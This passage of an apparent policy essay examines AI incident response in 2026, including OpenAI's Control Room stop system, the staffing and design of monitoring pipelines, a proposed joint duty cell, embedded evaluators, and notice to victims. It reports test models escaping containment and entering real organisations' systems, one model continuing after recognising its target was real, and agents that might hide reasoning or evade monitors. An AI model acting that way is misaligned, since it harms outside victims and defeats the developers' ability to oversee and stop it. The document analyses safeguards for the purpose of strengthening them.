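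Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely rubber-stamps a decision. They argue that most work on safety cases for AI concentrates on the moment of deployment and treats a model as safe because nobody found a problem in tests. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they base their safety case on careful decisions made throughout the design and update it until the aircraft is retired.

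OpenAI's rule partly addresses this criticism because it applies during development. Feakins and colleagues would probably still worry about splitting the argument among many jobs, because they criticise other researchers for dividing safety cases by phase. Several jobs may each look safe but share one weak connection. Researchers in a hurry will also be tempted to reuse an approved case for a job it doesn't quite fit. A developer could check for this by having someone from another team compare a few randomly chosen jobs with their safety cases every week.

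### Control Room

OpenAI enforces the link between jobs and safety cases through Control Room, its system for stopping research workloads, which it announced on 9 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. A research job registers with Control Room, which connects it to an approved safety case and gives it an identification number.
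2. The job includes this number whenever it requests output from a model.
3. The inference engine, which runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the engine refuses the request.

Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the instruction because the system briefly stores permissions to handle the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request until it works again. At launch, this protection covered frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to its other research within days. An outage therefore stops research, which gives research managers a good reason to keep the system working.

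OpenAI built the stop into the inference engines because research teams write their own job code and change it constantly. The engines use far fewer code paths, so the company can check them centrally. It also searches for unauthorised engines that might bypass the stop.

Both people and monitoring systems can give the stop instruction. CIOL mentions researchers, while ETV Bharat refers only to "a person". Neither account says whether an evaluator or a member of the deployment team may stop someone else's job, or who may restart it. The same kind of uncertainty delayed the response in September. That run continued for two and a half hours, of which the 35 seconds would have been about 0.4%, so faster software would barely have helped unless someone had also decided who should stop the run.

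Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have tested the system. CIOL points out that the company has published no independent performance results, no outside assessment of whether someone could bypass the system, and no figures on how often staff have used it or how many stops were mistaken. OpenAI itself also ran the July incident replay in which its new monitors raised an early alarm.

The stop has technical limits as well. It cuts off the model but not the rest of the job, so a program that the agent has already started could presumably keep running. It also covers only research, and the systems that serve customers have separate ways to take a model offline. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. The deployment team therefore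 needs a plan for repairing any damage.

### A thousand alerts for ten real problems

Whether a monitoring system should stop tasks automatically depends largely on how many false alarms it raises. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a week, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that flags 95% of harmful tasks and 0.1% of harmless ones would flag about 1,000 harmless tasks a week, along with nine or ten harmful ones.

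The monitor catches 9.5 of the 10 harmful tasks on average. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 tasks, which produces about 1,000 false alarms. Staff receive about 1,010 alerts, of which one in 106 is real. If each alert takes 20 minutes to check and a reviewer spends 30 hours a week on alerts, the company needs eleven reviewers. Connecting this monitor directly to Control Room would stop harmless work more than 140 times a day.

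An automated investigator could then examine each alert more closely as a second stage. In this example, it dismisses 95% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real alerts.

| Per week | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that people must check | About 1,010 | About 59 |
| Real alerts among them | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Hours of review | About 340 | About 20 |
| Reviewers needed for the volume | 11 | Fewer than 1 |
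| Harmful tasks missed by the system | 0.5 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

The second stage removes 94% of the review work, but the system would miss about 75 harmful tasks a year instead of 26. The number of staff falls by less than the review work, because someone has to be on duty at night even if only eight alerts arrive in a day. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes about six people working 30 hours each, the same number of duty officers that a UN operations centre needs. The company therefore goes from eleven reviewers to six.

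Reviewers miss real alerts too, especially when nearly everything they check is harmless. Suppose tired reviewers recognise 80% of the real alerts in the long queue, while reviewers with a short queue recognise 95%. They would then catch 7.6 harmful tasks a week with one stage and 8.1 with two, even though the extra filter discards some real alerts. One stage would catch more if reviewers handled the long queue almost as well as the short one, so a developer should measure how well they handle each before choosing a design.

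Making the first monitor more sensitive would reduce misses only slightly. If it flagged 99% of harmful tasks but its false alarm rate rose to 1%, the two stages together would still miss about 1.1 harmful tasks a week, because the investigator would still discard a tenth of the real alerts. People would also have nearly nine times as many alerts to check. Improving the investigator would be better. If it kept 99% of the real alerts from the original monitor, misses would fall to about 0.6 a week, and even if it let through twice as many false alarms as before, people would have only about 110 alerts to check.

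OpenAI monitors its agents in stages, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A first screen, which uses little compute, examines patterns inside the model. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent work, and an investigating agent reconstructs the whole case. The most sensitive work skips the first screen and goes straight to the reviewer. During the investigation, OpenAI separates security cases, which may require someone to intervene, from alignment cases, which researchers mainly want to study. This division between the teams is sensible because the duty officer doesn't have to read through research material overnight. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

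OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that passes the first screen, to find problems that the screen missed. This works well only for common failures. In the example, the first monitor misses one harmful task every two weeks, so a 5% sample would include a missed case about once every 40 weeks. Evaluators can learn much faster by secretly planting harmful tasks and counting how many the monitoring team catches.

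An earlier OpenAI monitor for its internal coding agents shows why such tests matter. It flagged every conversation that employees had independently reported, and it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*. Many of those alerts came from deliberate attack exercises. A reader of *How we monitor internal coding agents* on the forum LessWrong objected that matching employee reports is a weak test, since they do not include behaviour designed to avoid detection. Another commenter replied that current models would probably reveal a plan to avoid detection in their reasoning. That may be true today, but evaluators have to check it again for every new model.

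### A joint cell

A developer could set up a small joint cell to connect these teams. The design below is a proposal, and no developer has published a trial of it. The cell would have twelve members: a lead who reports to someone outside research and product, one specialist each from evaluation, monitoring, deployment, security and threat investigation, and six duty officers. The specialists would keep their usual managers but take daily tasks from the lead, as staff in a UN joint operations centre do.

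The cell would automatically receive urgent alerts, a calendar of evaluations and training runs, a calendar of launches and safeguard changes, the safety case for each agentic job, and outside reports of attacks or misuse. It would maintain the risk register, but each risk's owner would remain responsible for it. On 16 July, a cell with this information could have asked within hours whether the attack on Hugging Face matched one of OpenAI's own tests. It could not have raised an alarm about the escape because the test had no monitor, but it might have noticed beforehand that the monitor was missing.

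| When | Meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 15 minutes on new alerts and the next day's risky jobs | A named person for each open problem |
| Every week | One hour on the register and on changes to safeguards | Updated risks and requests for new tests |
| Before each stage review | Half a day with the model's owners | One joint account, including disagreements |
| Within a day of a serious incident | Everyone affected | A list of earlier assessments to reopen |

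The duty officer could stop any single research job for up to 24 hours without the researchers' consent. During that time, an executive with no responsibility for the job would have to decide whether it may resume, and it would stay stopped until then. The cell could also demand data from any team and suspend an approval after an incident. It could not decide on a release or extend its own hold. It also could not shut down a customer service, because shutting down a service that hospitals or companies rely on can also do harm. The cell would take those decisions to an executive, who would have to answer within an hour in an emergency.

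Teams would need a written list of the alerts that stop a job automatically. If an isolated job is confirmed to have connected to the outside world, it should be stopped immediately, before anyone discusses it. A vague sign of dishonesty should go to a person first. With the two-stage monitoring in the example, even stopping a job for every alert would interrupt harmless work about seven times a day, and a short list of automatic triggers would reduce this considerably.

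Researchers would probably object to the interruptions. A false alarm can waste expensive computing time, and an overly cautious duty officer may stop too many jobs. Limiting each hold to one job and one day limits the computing time lost, and publishing the number of mistaken stops within the company would show whether officers are too cautious. Managers could also object that twelve experienced people are hard to spare. That would be true at a small developer, where a rotating duty officer with a shared register might be enough.

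A joint cell could also weaken responsibility, because the owner of a risk may assume that the cell is handling it. This is a familiar problem with extra layers of control, and naming one owner for each risk only partly solves it. Urgent alerts may also crowd out slower analysis. The UN avoids this by having separate centres for current events and longer-term threats, but the proposed cell would have only its weekly meeting for slower analysis. If the lead kept cancelling that meeting, the company would need a separate group of analysts.

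A clear rule could have helped in September, even without a change in culture, because a person responded to the alert within minutes and OpenAI blamed the delay on confusion about the procedure. Still, procedures may not rescue a company whose staff do not take safety seriously. A duty officer who expects her manager to punish her for a false alarm will hesitate whatever the rules allow. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, arguing that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture.

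A developer could test whether the cell works with fairly little effort. Evaluators would plant harmless but realistic incidents for one month without the cell, as a baseline, and then for three months with it. They would plant them at random times, including weekends, and record how long it took to raise the alert, find its owner and stop the job.

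## How is risk analysis shared between developers, partners, evaluators and governments?

A joint cell can coordinate only teams inside one company. A developer with an alarming finding may also need a business partner to hold back a product or a rival to look for the same fault, but it cannot order either to do so. What they tell each other depends on contracts, voluntary agreements and a small amount of law.

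### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, so either company can release the same model to the public. In 2021 they set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board, according to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*. They agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. The review included a search for previously unnoticed capabilities. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board approved either company's deployments of models above the threshold, so formally neither could launch such a model alone. The board had no authority over training.

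GPT-4 was the first model to qualify. OpenAI said it learned valuable lessons from the review and would use them in designing its Preparedness Framework, but it did not list them.

Microsoft reportedly let real users try GPT-4 without the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to the investigation, Microsoft quietly tested the model in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, against OpenAI's advice.

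If this is accurate, the board failed on the first model it was meant to control. Microsoft probably didn't need OpenAI's help to run the test, since OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. A veto over a partner who already has the model works only if the partner respects it. Microsoft staff may also have seen a limited trial as a step before deployment. A joint board needs a rule for the smallest trial that counts as a deployment, perhaps any use by people outside the two companies. A technical lock that requires both companies' approval would be better still.

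It is unclear whether the board still operates. OpenAI warned in 2023 that the board's role might change. Neither company's published 2025 procedure clearly requires the other's consent.

### When a contractor runs the test

Developers also hire outside firms to build and run some of their tests. These firms offer more varied scenarios than a developer could build alone, but involving them can add to confusion about who is in charge of safety.

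On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Irregular, a security firm, supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and should retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular.

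Neither company took full responsibility for containment. Irregular supplied the test environment. Anthropic supplied the models, wrote the instructions and left off the safeguards used in its public service, to measure what the models could do without them. Either company could have checked the connection beforehand or watched the logs during the tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Irregular as the company that provided the internet access, but Anthropic promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is the right approach for a developer, because it knows more than its contractor about the model's capabilities and can refuse to start the test.

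Hardly anyone noticed the incidents at the time. The earliest happened in April, at least twelve weeks before Anthropic started looking for them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its own tests and stops all hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified all three incidents |
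| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public; it is still trying to reach one organisation |

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not detected anything themselves. In the most serious incident, a model obtained login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another incident affected 15 systems unrelated to the exercise.

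Only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed were part of the incidents. A reviewer who read a random 5% of the runs would have had about a 26% chance of seeing any of the six (1 − 0.95⁶). Checking before the tests began whether the machines were online would have taken much less work and protected every run. Developers also can't count on the model to stop by itself. One of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but another recognised this and continued. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

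Afterwards, Anthropic said it would monitor test transcripts more continuously, improve its investigation tools and check its suppliers more rigorously. It was also discussing an independent review with METR. Irregular said its own investigation was still under way, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that models had entered real companies' systems during tests. ITPro attributes incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by Irregular. A supplier with several large customers can pass the same fault to all of them, but it is also well placed to notice when a fault recurs. It has presumably promised each customer confidentiality, so a developer's contract should require the supplier to report any containment fault to all its customers within a day, without naming the customer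 where it occurred. The contract should also name who checks the isolation before each test and who can stop a test at night.

### What rivals can tell each other

Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is good evidence that developers can learn from each other quickly. But public reports often come late and have to leave out details that would help attackers.

Private channels avoid some of these problems. In 2023, OpenAI said it had started a working group in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to let developers confidentially disclose dangerous capabilities to each other. The group planned to cover test results and other evidence about matters such as biological weapons, self-replication and deception. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying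 capabilities. Each company still decides for itself how to respond to the information it receives.

Developers could find faults sooner by sharing what they notice. Suppose five developers use test environments from the same supplier, and each has a 10% chance per month of noticing a fault in them. A developer working alone would take ten months on average to find it. If all five shared their findings, each would have a 41% chance per month of learning about the fault (1 − 0.9⁵), and the average wait would fall to about two and a half months. The benefit would be smaller if all five tended to overlook the same things.

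The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader channel, an AI information sharing and analysis centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. Companies in other industries already pool reports of attacks through such centres. The proposed centre would circulate warnings about AI-related security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, which could help a hospital facing a new kind of attack. It is less obviously suited to a developer whose own test has escaped containment, because that developer would have to report itself.

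Competition law also limits cooperation between rivals. Broadly, they may not agree to restrict output or exchange commercial plans in ways that weaken competition. Warning each other about a faulty test environment should be fairly safe legally, since US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Agreeing to delay the next generation of models is much riskier. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff in September, but that rivals might find it hard to agree on one.

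Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Developers would probably face less legal risk if they used a common safety test that each had to pass in its own time, and even less if a law required the test. A company that doesn't want to share can also use competition law as an excuse.

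Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the useful part of a warning is often the secret part. If a developer discovers that a certain training method teaches models to hide their reasoning, a warning that doesn't name the method would give its rivals only a general reason to be careful.

### OpenAI's proposal for common checks

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should be allowed to exceed human abilities. They presented the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* as a starting point for shared safety standards. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before building a model beyond an agreed threshold. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor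 a model's behaviour.

OpenAI said that its pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that common standards would keep a cautious company from falling behind the others. This argument partly answers Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause.

A shared threshold requires a shared measure, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model goes through a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that came next. For example, a model that gave each correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

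Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute within one company, but it is difficult to compare between companies. Suppose two models each give the same passage an overall probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰. One developer's software divides the passage into 100 tokens, so its model's perplexity is 2³, or 8. The other's divides it into 150 tokens, so its model's perplexity is 2², or 4. The second model looks twice as good, although both predict the passage equally well.

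According to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but outsiders can't verify the figures because they depend on the company's internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. If each developer measures its own models and decides when it has passed, a common standard adds little to developers' existing frameworks.

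### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator could check such measurements only with enough access. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center test whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources, and the centre found them ineffective at both. For years, outside evaluations often took place shortly before release and covered only the final version of a model.

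Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is no longer enough. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that a model can cause serious harm inside the company long before release. Many risks also depend on things that a test of the model can't detect, such as whether the company's monitors cover all uses of the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells or hopes to sell its services as an evaluator, but the Hugging Face break-in supports the conclusion.

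In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and then Altman pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research institute GovAI, recommended that the assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also called for clear escalation mechanisms. Without them, an evaluator who finds an urgent problem early in a quarter might be able to raise it only with the team responsible.

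Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content. The two organizations negotiated these terms. Reuters had reported a few days before the announcement that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published.

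Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations on different terms.

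| Evaluator and host | Size or length | What they examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against the developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff and may withhold some information |
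| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI makes the final decision on much of what the assessors investigate and, in many cases, approves the members of their teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The headline goes too far. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. METR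 sets its own priorities within the training run it examines.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's research may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check.

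Apollo's team will at least have more time than earlier reviewers, with about 500 working days. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit had six days on site, or at most 18 working days in total. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Talking to employees

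Access to staff is the most contentious part of OpenAI's terms. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. If someone not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet.

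Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. It has to find the evidence independently or ask OpenAI to formally attest that the claim is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be wrong about what happened. But an engineer who isn't on the list must first tell OpenAI that she wants to talk, and the company fired three researchers that year after investigating their contacts with an outsider. METR had proposed private interviews with staff, which would protect her better.

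Even METR's wider access at Anthropic has an important gap: METR may not see a model's architecture, which can affect whether people can follow the model's reasoning and therefore whether monitoring works. Anthropic has a real trade secret to protect, but it could still let METR ask the model's designers specific questions and publish which ones they declined to answer.

Under all of these arrangements, the company still decides whether to train or release a model. An embedded evaluator can embarrass an executive who ignores a finding, but only after the report is published. The evaluator should be able to take urgent findings directly to the board's safety committee, which would have to reply in writing within a few days.

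### Government institutes

Government evaluators have more standing, but not necessarily more power. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. By OpenAI's own account in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the institutes' work on capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse led to concrete improvements, but OpenAI decided which ones to make. Under a voluntary agreement, an institute can report that a safeguard is weak, but the developer can still launch the model.

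Government institutes may be able to compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence about what terrorists or hostile states are trying to do, which a non-profit usually can't do. They also test models from several developers and could notice that one company's safeguards are much weaker than another's. But a developer may be reluctant to tell a government everything, because the same government might later regulate it or want to use its models for hacking.

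Whoever tests a model has to explain how they got the score. OpenAI wants evaluators to disclose the exact system they tested, the tools it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, the resources they used and how they checked the results. Without these details, a second institute that gets a lower score can't tell whether the model is safer or the first institute tried harder.

### Telling the victim

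Most of these channels connect people who already know they are dealing with AI risk, but the owner of a system that a model has entered may not know about it. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face break-in. The site was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was accessed in June 2026, but the access was not discovered until August and was reported on 10 September.

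The entry therefore went undiscovered for between one and three months, and reporting it took another 10 to 40 days. The second delay is harder to excuse, because the owner of a health portal can start checking its own records as soon as it hears that something might be wrong, even if establishing what the model did takes longer. Anthropic told the three organisations within about three days of identifying its incidents, while it was still investigating. A first notice can be short and uncertain, as long as the developer sends a fuller one later.

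California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If the same limit had applied to the Medicare case, the report would have been on time only if the incident was discovered on 26 August or later. SB 53 concerns reports to the state, but the victim also needs to be told.

The day before the Medicare report, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer supported such a duty in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane wrote that companies should have to give affected parties prompt written notice when a model gets around another organisation's security controls without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. The duty would cover models in development and testing, where many of the 2026 incidents happened.

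Under this wording, "prompt" could mean a day or a month. The wording may also exclude cases where a model enters a system with no working protection, because the model may not have got around any security control. The system's owner still needs to know about these cases. A better rule would require developers to give notice whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission, and to send the first message within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect it.

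### Who could trust a shared analysis body?

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reporting protocols, so that countries and companies can act together more easily. Someone would have to receive the reports, compare them and warn the right people. No existing body clearly does this for all the relationships above.

A shared body would need reports of near misses as well as successful break-ins, because a test that was connected to the internet by mistake matters even if the model never used the connection. It would need staff who can read an agent's logs, and a contact at each developer who must reply to a warning within a set time and say what the company checked and found. It would also need permission to pass on a warning without revealing its source. With all of this in place, it could have asked every customer of Irregular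 to check their tests as soon as one of them reported a fault.

Trust in a shared risk-analysis service would depend on who hosts it. Developers would be most comfortable with an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, but the public would have good reason to doubt warnings from an organisation that developers run. An intelligence agency could protect secrets and draw on its own sources, as Britain's new AI Threat Assessment Centre is meant to do, but foreign developers would be much less willing to send it details of their models' weaknesses. A non-profit such as METR has some credibility with both sides, but it depends on companies to give it access.

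An independent body set up by law and funded by a levy on all large developers would be the most credible choice. No single company could threaten its budget, and it could protect voluntary safety reports with the kind of confidentiality the FAA has proposed for aviation. It should begin with containment failures, because a developer gives away few trade secrets by reporting that a test machine was online, and everyone else could use the warning the same day.

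The body would also have to accept reports from victims. A hospital or government office that finds a strange intruder in its network can't tell which of a dozen developers to call, and the developer responsible may not yet know about the intrusion. If developers had to give the body a confidential schedule of their hacking tests, its staff could check which tests were running at the time and contact the likely source.
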